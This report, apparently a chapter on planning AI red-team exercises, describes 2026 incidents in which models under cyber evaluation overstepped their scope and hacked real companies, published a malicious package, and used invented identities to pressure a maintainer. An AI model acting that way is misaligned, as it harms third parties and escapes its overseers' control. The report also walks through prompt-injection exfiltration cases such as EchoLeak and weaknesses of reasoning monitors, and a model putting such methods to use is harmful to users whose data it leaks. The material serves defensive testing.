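An organisation can waive its own legal claims, but it cannot give permission on behalf of its cloud host or model supplier, or promise that prosecutors will not bring charges. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but that policy does not bind private claimants or other countries. A public programme also does not provide planted data, a stop signal or a contact who knows that a test is under way. A red team that wants to pursue an attacker's goal to the end therefore needs its own agreement with the owner.

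### The ranges that failed in 2026

In 2026, AI models attacked real organisations during exercises that testers had meant to limit to fictional ones. Before releasing a model, developers commission these tests to find out how well it can hack, and they usually switch off the filters that would block hacking in the public version.

Most of the incidents involved Irregular's ranges. One scenario tested whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company reach sensitive data in a production database. Irregular's engineers invented a name for the company and checked whether any real company or website used it, but they missed a little-known domain. They gave the models the name and the simulated target's internal addresses. The range was also unintentionally connected to the internet. In a handful of runs, models broke into the real domain, which lacked several common protections.

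Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found its cases by looking back. After OpenAI disclosed in July that models it was testing had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, spread over six runs:

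- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the company that shared the invented name. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.
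- A model that Anthropic uses only for internal research could not reach its assigned target. It scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application.

The prompts in all six runs stated that the model had no internet access but set no limits on where it could search. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations before it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

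In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed, bringing the total to seven runs. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. Irregular traces the problem to a single scenario, but Anthropic's July report says each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. The shared name explains only the Opus 4.7 runs, while all the runs had the open connection, which looks like the more important fault.

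Three other developers disclosed incidents at Irregular. On August 4, OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had exploited a real website that shared the fictional target's name, then found and used credentials to operate the site. Irregular had told OpenAI that it knew of no effect beyond the site's own data. Meta confirmed a case the same week, saying that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given a model internet access and that the model had exploited a flaw in a third party's service (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). The Information, a technology news site, identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had altered the victim's internal systems.

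Google did not confirm its incidents until September 18, though they had happened in May and Irregular said it had notified the developers concerned in late July. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini model got into three companies' systems, once by guessing passwords and twice with credentials it found in a public repository. Google said the model stopped when it determined that the companies were real. Google also said the companies suffered no damage, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026).

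### UK AISI's open range

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) connected its range to the internet on purpose, so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break through simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

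In the most serious sequence, the agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's volunteer maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the behaviour began, and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

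By these figures, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs. Irregular puts its own incidents at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. The gap is smaller than it looks because AISI's runs were not independent. One agent left public messages explaining how to reuse accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them. AISI attributes most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity by a single agent. The testers could have wiped everything between runs in a sealed range, but not on the public internet.

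The written scope was also incomplete. According to OpenAI, the task prompt named the networks that agents could attack and several systems that they could not, but gave no rules for using the internet. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to wrongly conclude that it could solve the task only by going outside the scope. The error can't fully explain the behaviour, because AISI also saw it in some runs where the agent had everything it needed.

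### Whether "misconfiguration" is an adequate description

Irregular, Meta and OpenAI all attributed the Irregular incidents to a misconfiguration. Irregular argues that the incident with the shared name reveals nothing notable about any particular model, because most leading models could easily exploit such a poorly protected site. Google likewise does not count its incidents as misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions. In July, Anthropic similarly called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, reasoning that the models had attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of the simulation.

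Anthropic has since withdrawn that judgement, saying it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models wrote in their reasoning. To test the explanation, its researchers restarted the models partway through the recorded runs and changed the evidence in front of them. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm but didn't meaningfully change what it did. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that were shown single pieces of the evidence, without the earlier part of the run, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concludes that the model read the evidence in a biased way and was reckless in pursuing its task.

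Opus 4.7, by contrast, correctly identified the target as a real company in its written reasoning, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A clearer statement of scope might well have prevented that incident, but the evidence on Mythos 5 gives planners less reason to rely on instructions alone.

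Anthropic also built a simulated version of a task with no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates may not carry over to real systems. In the replication of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, has agreed to investigate all four incidents with access to Anthropic's transcripts and staff.

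Security specialists outside the companies also disagree. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy calls keeping models off the internet during tests a matter of "basic control measures", while Matt Fredrikson, head of the testing company Gray Swan, suspects that existing best practices are no longer enough. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls what AISI saw "genie behavior", which suggests a wish granted in a way the wisher never intended.

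"Misconfiguration" is a fair explanation of how the models in Irregular's ranges reached real systems, but not of what they did there or why three Claude models responded so differently to signs that their targets were real. At AISI, it doesn't explain even the access, because the connection was deliberate. A range builder has to fix the network in either case. The dispute matters more for how much to trust the agent once the network is fixed.

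### What the testers changed

According to Semafor, Irregular cut off internet access for all the models it tests and does not plan to restore it until it has a new way of containing them. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and resumed them under new conditions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out those conditions, which are close to rules of engagement for AI agents. Most of the faults in the summer's exercises now have a matching remedy:

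| Fault | Remedy |
|---|---|
| A range that should have been sealed had an internet connection | Anthropic asks testers to block the internet by default and check the block before every evaluation |
| AISI connected its range without close limits | AISI is adding fine-grained network controls, and staff must justify each decision to allow access |
| An invented name matched a real domain | Irregular plans to recheck names continuously, since people register new domains all the time |
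| Prompts did not say what was out of bounds | Anthropic wants every prompt to list targets, permitted actions and network limits |
| Some tasks had no permitted solution that the agent could find | AISI and Anthropic want testers to confirm that each task is solvable within its scope |
| Nobody was watching the runs closely enough to intervene | AISI is introducing live monitoring that can block actions, and Anthropic asks testers for monitoring that ends the run |

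Anthropic also wants testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which remain valid if someone connects the range to the internet by mistake. If the prompt instead says "You do not have internet access", that mistake makes it false, and the model may then take a real website for a simulated one.

Monitoring is difficult because, as Irregular points out, its logs are full of attacks that are nearly all legitimate parts of the exercise, so ordinary security software raises alarms constantly. The real incidents usually came hundreds of steps into a run. When Anthropic tested its new live monitors on the incidents, they reliably caught the behaviour. A separate monitor, which reviews models' written reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it concluded from the reasoning that nothing was real. A monitor that checks network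 traffic against the list of permitted targets would be harder to mislead in this way.

The testers also have to agree on the set-up with the developers. A source told Sabin that Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so the two sides had different expectations of how the tests would run. Irregular now plans to document each exercise's set-up and assumptions with its customers. OpenAI said in August that it would review how it agrees with outside testers on scope, isolation, credential handling, stop conditions and incident reporting.

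### The response of lawmakers and regulators

US Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on August 7 (Blunt Rochester, 2026). She questioned Meta's containment and live detection, and how the company decides to authorise tests with reduced safeguards. The question about authorisation applies to the developer even when an outside company builds the range.

The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2, its AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for developers of the most powerful models, who must assess and reduce the risks those models pose. The Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since August 10, sets out how the Commission examines models and runs proceedings that can lead to a fine. On October 9, the Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel on AI, partly to discuss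 incidents in which developers lost control of models.

Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Citing Euronews, Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the Office's first requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

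On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. According to the summary of that report in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), proceedings could open in December or slip to January, and a company that broke the rules could be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

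The Commission may lack the authority to fine anyone for these incidents, because the AI Act exempts research and the models were being tested. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Some legal experts doubt that the Act covers this.

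## Scenarios that look for misconfiguration

Irregular's ranges failed because they had an unintended internet connection, and red teams look for the same kind of fault in the systems they test. The attacker in such a scenario needs few resources. Northmoor's planners could give the red team only the company's domain name and define success as reading the fictional personnel record without logging in.

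### Six recurring faults

Researchers who test AI deployments keep reporting the same faults:

- Interfaces without a login. An API that a company built for its own programs may answer anyone who can reach it. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found a customer-records server that its owner had meant for internal use. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records containing names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses.
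- Dashboards open by default. A dashboard is a page from which administrators control a system. Some AI software comes with no login on it because the developers expect the owner to keep it on a private network. Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026), in *InferD*, give the example of Ray, an open-source framework for running AI work across many machines.
- Access tokens that permit too much. A token is a string of characters that a program presents instead of a password. If Northmoor's chatbot fills its retrieval store using a token that can read every personnel file, the store will contain letters that most employees have no right to see.
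- Secrets left in code. Anyone who can read the code can use the passwords and keys in it. In the Clearview case, MITRE records that the credentials in the repository led to unreleased apps and to access tokens for Slack, a workplace chat service. Marr, in *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, found AI projects with fixed passwords in their set-up examples, which owners can easily copy into a live system.
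- Agents with more rights than their task needs. Marr, who works for the security company Intruder, also found an open installation of Flowise, a program for building AI agents, that held a large collection of saved credentials. Flowise hid the credentials themselves from visitors, but a visitor might still have been able to use the tools that the agent operated with them.
- Customers sharing poorly separated hosting. Software that runs models often saves intermediate results from one request to speed up the next. Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, cite research showing that a customer who shares this cache with others can reconstruct their prompts from the way it behaves.

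Carelessness only partly explains why servers are left open. Hammouchi and Lenzini argue that open servers are predictable when developers assume a trusted network and leave the owner to provide one. Their other example is Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own hardware. By default, it accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but the documented set-up for several users opens it to the network. According to LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026), Ollama has no login and its maintainers do not plan to add one. An owner who follows the instructions but forgets to set up a firewall therefore ends up with a public server.

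Hou and colleagues describe Ollama as publicly exposed from the start. Hammouchi and Lenzini say the owner has to change a setting first, and SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* supports their account. The change is quick, but because exposure depends on it, a red team should examine how the owner installed the software as well as which software it is.

### The test of McKinsey's assistant Lilli

The consulting firm McKinsey launched Lilli, an AI platform, in 2023 to help staff search its research, analyse documents and ask questions. By early 2026 more than 70% of its roughly 43,000 employees were using it. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* describes how an AI agent broke into Lilli. CodeWall is a start-up that sells automated attack testing, and its founder, Paul Price, says he is its only employee. Price had asked a model to suggest prominent organisations with public disclosure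 policies, and it picked McKinsey. He told The Stack, a technology news site, that he thought McKinsey's policy authorised the test.

The agent started with a domain name and no credentials. It found public documentation for more than 200 interfaces, 22 of which required no login. One of the 22 had an SQL injection flaw, an old type of coding error that makes a database run part of a user's input as a command. The agent used it to get into Lilli's production database. It also found that Lilli did not always check whether users were entitled to the records they asked for. Combining the two flaws let it read individual employees' search histories.

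CodeWall says the agent had read and write access to the whole database within two hours. Price put the cost of running the model at $20.

The missing logins were misconfigurations, while the injection flaw and the missing per-user checks were errors in the software. The attack needed both kinds of fault, because a login would have kept strangers from reaching the injection flaw, and the open interface might have revealed very little without that flaw. A report that assessed settings and code separately could have rated each problem as minor.

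According to Price, McKinsey's own tools and outside penetration testers had missed the problem for more than two years, and a widely used web scanner also missed it in CodeWall's test. This is some evidence that an attacker who adapts can find problems that a checklist misses, but it comes from only one system, and Price sells an alternative to checklist testing.

CodeWall says the following was within the agent's reach:

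| Material | Count |
|---|---|
| Chat messages, stored as plain text | 46.5 million |
| Files | 728,000 |
| Passages of documents in the retrieval store | 3.68 million |
| User accounts | 57,000 |
| AI assistants that staff had set up | 384,000 |
| Model configurations, including system prompts | 95, covering 12 types of model |

McKinsey closed the holes quickly once it knew about them:

- On February 28, 2026, the agent found the injection flaw. CodeWall confirmed the full chain of attack the same day and documented 27 findings.
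- On March 1, CodeWall emailed a summary to McKinsey's security team.
- On March 2, McKinsey's head of information security replied and asked for detailed evidence. McKinsey secured all the interfaces that had lacked a login, took its development environment offline and blocked public access to the documentation.
- On March 9, CodeWall published its account. Price told The Stack that McKinsey's staff had proofread and amended the text and agreed to the date.
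- On March 11, McKinsey published a response.

### What the agent actually read

According to McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026), an investigation supported by an outside forensics firm found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information.

McKinsey's denial contradicts CodeWall less than it first appears to, because it covers only client information that someone did read, whereas CodeWall's totals mostly describe what the agent could have read. The denial also doesn't cover employee identifiers, which CodeWall says the agent retrieved. But 46.5 million messages from consultants must include a great deal about clients, so an agent that sampled many of them would probably have seen client information. McKinsey's finding also depends on how much its logs recorded, which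 it has not made public.

The two sides disagree more directly about the files. A person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times (*McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*) that the company stored the files separately and that they were "never at risk". If so, the agent had only a list of 728,000 file names. CodeWall says the names were sensitive in themselves, and that direct download links were available to anyone who knew where to look. It also told the newspaper that the agent stopped trying to open files once it discovered the problems.

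D'Angelo, a co-founder of the AI testing company Promptfoo, points out in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that CodeWall did not publish its exact inputs, so the public record can't prove every count or step. D'Angelo still thinks the record supports the general account of the attack. BeyondMachines' *Autonomous Agent Exploits SQL Injection in McKinsey AI Platform Lilli* reports that independent analysts doubted whether CodeWall's figures came from records the agent had retrieved. The figures may instead be row counts. A database can report that a table has 46.5 million rows without anyone reading the messages in it.

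The break-in is credible because McKinsey confirmed the flaw and quickly repaired it. The totals are best treated as CodeWall's estimate of the exposure. If the two companies had agreed on the exercise beforehand, they could have resolved much of the remaining uncertainty by planting a record, like the one on Northmoor's planning sheet, and keeping a log that neither could edit.

### Why an ordinary flaw reached so far

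The database exposed by Lilli's SQL injection flaw also held the system prompts that governed the model's answers. An attacker who could write to the database could therefore have altered the advice that thousands of consultants received, without tricking the model or changing Lilli's code. This would have been tampering as well as theft. CodeWall does not report having altered a prompt.

D'Angelo extends the point to the rules that decide which documents the model retrieves and whose records it may use. If those rules are stored in the same database as everything else, someone who changes them can make the assistant present another employee's history as part of a normal answer. He concludes that the AI did not affect how the agent got in but greatly affected what it could have done afterwards.

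Whether a changed prompt leaves a trace depends on what the owner has set up. Many databases can record who changed a row and when, and an owner can keep prompts under version control, as programmers do with code. CodeWall's claim that a changed prompt leaves no trace in any log is therefore too broad, though it is more plausible that, as CodeWall also says, few organisations protect their prompts in this way.

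Northmoor's planners need to know whether the account that saves chat messages can also write to the system prompt. If it can, they should add a second target to the exercise, such as a harmless marker that the red team tries to place in a test copy of the prompt. A team looking only for personnel records might get into the database, take its record and stop without checking whether it could also change the prompt.

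### ShadowRay and the dispute over an open default

In the ShadowRay campaign, criminals attacked AI systems without needing a coding error like Lilli's. Ray is built to distribute work across a cluster of machines, so its job interface lets users run any code they choose there. PromptRiskDB's *ShadowRay*, a copy of the ATLAS case study AML.CS0023, notes that the interface has no login and that the default configuration may expose the cluster to the internet. Anyone who finds an exposed cluster can use it as its owner would.

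MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay* (2024) dates the campaign from September 2023 to March 2024 and names education, cryptocurrency and biopharmaceuticals among the sectors affected. The attackers used their victims' processors to mine cryptocurrency and stole password hashes, which are scrambled copies of passwords. Oligo, the security company that discovered the campaign, says the attackers compromised thousands of servers.

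The ShadowRay attackers were mainly after computing power, so a scenario based on ShadowRay should also count running a small, harmless job on the owner's machines as a success. If stealing a document were the only success condition, a red team could attack an open Ray cluster, find no documents and report that the company was safe.

Ray's open interface is listed in the public register of software flaws as CVE-2023-48022, but Ray's maintainers dispute that it is a vulnerability. They say Ray is meant only for strictly controlled networks and that owners must provide security outside the cluster. According to *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), much of the security world continued to treat the flaw as real, and both the US government's vulnerability database and Google's list it.

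The maintainers have a reasonable case for not calling this a vulnerability. Ray's function is to run other people's code, and a cluster with a login would still need a protected network. But a warning in the documentation did not stop owners from exposing their clusters to the internet. The label also matters because developers who accept that they have a vulnerability usually release a corrected version, which owners who update regularly receive. Lumelsky and Elbaz of Oligo noted that Ray's users had no corrected version to install. An owner could apply every update and still have an open cluster. The outcome for a red team is the same either way, so its report should describe the open interface and what it allowed, whatever the developers call it.

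In early November 2025, Oligo found a different group of attackers, using the name IronErn440, taking over Ray clusters in the same way. The campaign may have begun as early as September 2024. The attackers spread from one cluster to another, mined cryptocurrency and limited their processor use to about 60% so that owners would be less likely to notice. They probably used a language model to generate some of their programs, judging by the comments in the code. Rival groups had found the same clusters, and the attackers shut down one another's mining software.

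The attackers distributed their programs through GitLab, a site for sharing code. GitLab removed their account on November 5 after Oligo reported it. By November 10, they were active in a repository on GitHub, a similar site. They lost that repository on November 17 and opened another the same day.

Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of its original research. It confirmed only a portion of them as vulnerable or compromised, and the total includes honeypots, which are decoys that researchers set up to observe attackers.

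Honeypots also show that attackers want more from AI servers than processing power. Hammouchi and Lenzini built one that imitates model servers and other AI services but never runs anything a visitor submits. During its first deployment, three sources sent it a program that collects cloud credentials. An attacker could use such credentials to move from a forgotten test server to the owner's main systems.

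### How many AI servers are open

Ollama has attracted the most surveys, and their totals differ enormously. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) shows one reason. Censys, which maps the internet, first found 21,100 machines running Ollama. It then removed about half of them because they offered so many unrelated services that they were probably honeypots. insecurestack, in *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, repeated a search that the security group Cisco Talos had made seven months earlier. These and four other surveys compare as follows:

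| Survey | Date | Method | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | April 2025 | Searched an index of internet services for 15 AI programs, then sent requests to a sample | 320,102 services, including 155,423 running Ollama; 309 of 384 sampled Ollama services answered without a login |
| Censys | September 2025 | One-day snapshot without likely honeypots, then two questions to each model | 10,600 Ollama machines, of which 1,500 answered |
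| SentinelLABS | Published January 2026 | Repeated scans over 293 days, with Censys | 175,108 Ollama machines, 36% of them seen only once |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | Continuous scanning | 12,269 Ollama servers without a login |
| Marr | Early 2026 | Scanned about a million services, found partly through web addresses beginning with "ai" or "llm", and sent "Hello" to Ollama servers | 1,652 of more than 5,200 Ollama servers answered |
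| insecurestack | April 2026 | Repeated the Cisco Talos search | More than 25,000 Ollama servers, compared with 1,139 in September 2025 |

SentinelLABS' figure is high partly because it includes every machine that appeared at any time in 293 days. About 23,000 of those machines were persistently exposed. Together with the counts from Censys, LeakIX and insecurestack, this suggests that between 10,000 and 25,000 Ollama servers are exposed on a typical day. Hou and colleagues' figure is far above that range and may include old entries and decoys. Their total also counts multiple services from the same owner. One domain accounted for 6,206 services at two network addresses.

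insecurestack argues that better indexing can't explain a 22-fold rise in seven months. Yet Censys found about 10,600 probable Ollama machines in the same month that Cisco Talos found 1,139, so the earlier search must have missed most of them. The real increase was probably closer to twofold.

The surveys also use different definitions of "open". Hou and colleagues counted a server as open if it answered any of several requests, including one to list its models, while Censys and Marr counted it only if the model replied to a message. That accounts for some of the gap between the 80% in Hou and colleagues' survey and the 14% and 31% in the other two.

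The differences between programs are more informative than the totals. Hou and colleagues sampled 381 servers running Open WebUI, a chat interface, and found two that answered without a login. Marr found 24 open among more than 12,000. The share was higher for Flowise, with 92 open out of more than 2,650. People who run these programs face the same pressures and make the same mistakes, so the gap supports Hammouchi and Lenzini's view that whether a server is left open depends in large part on the software's design.

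Agents' tools have a similar problem. Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Zhou and colleagues identified 7,973 live MCP servers and found that 40.55% offered their tools to anyone. Most of the open servers they examined were tests or demonstrations, so the customer database was an exception. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested 414 servers in July 2026 and found that 91.8% lacked OAuth, a standard way of logging in and granting access to an account. A server without OAuth isn't necessarily open, because it can require a fixed key instead. In Zhou and colleagues' survey, about 70% of servers lacked OAuth, compared with the 40.55% that were open.

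Padilla's tests did more than check for a login, and they found 68 flaws serious enough to report. Over about three days, 41.6% of the servers on one list disappeared, so a red team using last month's inventory of a company's servers may look for machines that no longer exist and miss their replacements.

### What red teams find behind the login

Zhou and colleagues tested 119 MCP servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each server's login process. Researchers can learn little from internet surveys about what an ordinary employee can reach after logging in, so the best evidence comes from companies' own red teams.

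NVIDIA's AI Red Team has assessed dozens of AI applications, mostly before release. Its three most significant findings are applications that run model-written code without isolating it, retrieval stores with poor permissions, and chat windows that load links or images from a model's answer, which lets data escape. The retrieval store problem is the closest to a pure misconfiguration, and NVIDIA commonly sees three causes: the permissions may be wrong in the original document system, the store may copy documents using a token with too much read access, or a change in permissions may take too long to reach the store.

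Each of these would need a different test at Northmoor. The disciplinary letter in an open folder is an error in the original system, which the chatbot makes easier to find. To check for an excessive token, the team can compare what an ordinary account can open directly with what the chatbot will quote to that account. To check for delay, the planners can remove an account's access to a planted document and measure how long the chatbot keeps answering its questions about the document.

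Microsoft's red team has published lessons and cases rather than a ranking of faults, but these also include problems with ordinary maintenance and permissions, such as the outdated component in its video-processing application. Neither company says how often each fault occurred. NVIDIA's list reflects significance as well as frequency, and a team that works mostly on applications before release will see few of the settings that staff change later.

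NVIDIA also often finds that too many people can write to a retrieval store, which is harder to fix than a missing login. An assistant that summarises email, for example, has to read messages from strangers, so the owner can't block those messages without removing the feature. NVIDIA suggests letting users exclude outside email or search it separately, and keeping a more tightly controlled set of documents for subjects such as personnel policy.

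## Scenarios that try to take data out

In a data-theft scenario, the red team has to obtain data that the attacker it is simulating should not have. An AI deployment holds four kinds of data worth stealing: records in ordinary storage, documents that an assistant can read while it works for a user, training data that the model has memorised, and the model's weights. The scenarios differ in what access the attacker starts with and in how much data is taken, from one salary figure to a terabyte of weights.

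| Target | Attacker's starting access | What the tester plants or measures | What counts as a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored records | The company's domain name, or one ordinary account | Fictional records with reference numbers nobody could guess | The team produces a number from a record that its account may not read |
| Data an assistant can read | Only the ability to send the company an email or document | A fictional record in a test employee's files, and a server that the testers control | The record's number reaches that server |
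| Memorised training data | Permission to send the model prompts, or a downloaded copy of it | Random strings placed in the training data | The model produces a planted string, or ranks it far above chance |
| Weights | An account or program inside the network that holds them | A dummy file as large as the real one | More of the file gets out than the owner had decided to tolerate |

### Stored records

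MITRE's ATLAS treats collection (gathering data) and exfiltration (getting it out of the network) as separate tactics. Attackers commonly collect from software repositories, cloud file storage, and stores of packaged programs and models. They may limit the size of what they send out.

A planning sheet should therefore state whether success means gaining access to the data or taking it out. The difference hardly matters for a single personnel record at Northmoor, because a tester who can see the reference number on a screen can write it down. Copying the whole retrieval store takes longer and creates traffic that somebody might notice, so a team that could open every file has not yet shown that it could take them all out.

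Planting several records is more useful than planting one. Northmoor could put one in the salary folder, another among the disciplinary letters and a third in last month's backup, each with its own number. If the team retrieves the number from the backup, better permissions on the chatbot won't solve the problem. The report should also count separately what the team could list, what it opened and what it took away, since confusion between these largely caused the argument over the records reachable at Lilli.

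### EchoLeak

An assistant usually works with its user's permissions, so an attacker who can steer it doesn't need any of their own. The best-known example is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and other Microsoft programs. Researchers at the start-up Aim Security found it in January 2025.

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe an attacker who has no account at the target company and cannot query its Copilot, but can email an employee. When the employee later asks Copilot a work question, Copilot may retrieve that email together with internal documents, follow instructions hidden in the email, and send confidential information to a server that the attacker controls. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the data at risk could include anything Copilot had access to, such as chat histories, stored documents and Teams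 conversations. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told the site that Copilot's default configuration had left most organisations exposed.

Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee doesn't have to open the email or follow a link. In Reddy and Gujral's account, the employee still has to use Copilot, whereas *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) describes Copilot as scanning email in the background. A tester repeating the exercise on another assistant should have a test employee ask ordinary questions, and should record them, because an assistant may never retrieve the planted email if nobody asks about anything related to it.

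To guard against this kind of attack, Microsoft filtered incoming text for hidden instructions, filtered Copilot's answers for links, and restricted the sites from which the answer page could load content. Aim's researchers got past all three defenses. Gruss told Goldman that they had spent about three months working out how Copilot functioned. That is longer than the several weeks RAND allows a tier 2 attacker but well within the means of a criminal syndicate.

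Microsoft first tried to fix the flaw in April 2025, discovered related problems in May, and completed the fix on its own servers that month, so customers had nothing to install. Aim and Microsoft made the flaw public on June 11. Gruss called five months very long for a flaw of this kind and attributed the delay partly to the flaw's novelty, since Aim had to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them.

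Microsoft said it had fixed the flaw before any customer was affected, and Gruss knew of no evidence that anyone had been targeted. But victims would have been unlikely to notice, because the researchers' email also told Copilot not to mention it, and the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image. How reassuring these statements are therefore depends on whether Microsoft's records would have shown an attack.

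Sources also disagree about how serious and how new EchoLeak was. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft from a production system, and they describe earlier attacks as largely theoretical. But *Trust No AI* (2024) records a Copilot flaw from February 2024 that also began with an email and ended with data from the victim's inbox on an attacker's server, though the victim had to click a link. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, counted similar attacks on a dozen products. EchoLeak was new in that it needed no click, and the only people known to have used it are those who reported it.

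### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

A few days later, Willison described the general pattern in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). An attacker can steal data through an AI agent that has access to private data, reads content an attacker could have written, and can communicate with the outside world. Each of these is a normal feature, and three different departments might approve them for good reasons. Northmoor's chatbot already reads personnel documents. If the company added job applicants' CVs to the retrieval store, strangers could write some of the text that the chatbot reads. If the chat window then loaded images from other websites, the chatbot would meet all three conditions.

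The aggrieved employee on Northmoor's planning sheet doesn't need the third condition, because they read the chatbot's answers directly. An outsider who sends a CV never sees the answers, so they need a way to get the data out.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the pattern into a design rule, using an email assistant as its example. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and changing things or communicating externally. The third property is broader than Willison's because it also covers actions that do harm without sending data out, such as deleting a file.

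The rule is useful for planning, but it offers less protection than its diagram suggests. The version of the diagram reprinted in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) labels any combination of two properties "Safe", while the text claims only that the rule avoids the most serious consequences. An assistant with private data, untrusted inputs and no way to send data out could still give its user a false answer. Designers may also be wrong about which properties their agent has. Microsoft believed it had blocked the ways Copilot could send data out, so Copilot might have appeared to satisfy the rule.

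The same research team reported three more zero-click routes in Copilot on December 3, 2026 (Simonovich, 2026, *ReLeak*). The networking company Cato Networks had bought Aim by then. According to Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, all three began with an unread email, and each used a different feature to get the data out: displaying images, creating files or running code. Copilot's code tool was supposed to have no network access. Cato reported the flaws between July 29 and August 20, and Microsoft fixed them on its servers between September 17 and November 15. Cato knows of no affected customers.

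Other teams found further leaks in Microsoft's assistants the same year. In June, *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) described a flaw that could be exploited with one click. In August, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* reported on CoSnitch, in which the security company Varonis combined malicious links with tampering in the assistant's saved memory. These findings suggest that fixing one leak does little to prevent the next, and that a red team should repeat its test whenever an assistant gains a feature. They don't establish that Copilot is less secure than its competitors, since a product used in so many offices attracts more researchers.

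The server that receives the planted number is a better place to watch for a leak than the company's own network. In ShadowLeak, another flaw from 2025, an email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research tool search a connected Gmail account and send what it found to an attacker's website. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out, the victim's browser and company network might have no trace of it. A tester who monitored only that network would have recorded a theft like this as a failed attack. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there is no sign of a campaign against real users.

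The owner can still learn from a failed attempt if the testers record how far it got. The assistant may have ignored the planted email, retrieved it without following its instructions, or fetched the fictional record but found no way to send it. In the last case, only one remaining safeguard prevented the leak, and the owner should find out which one.

### Planted strings and the exposure measure

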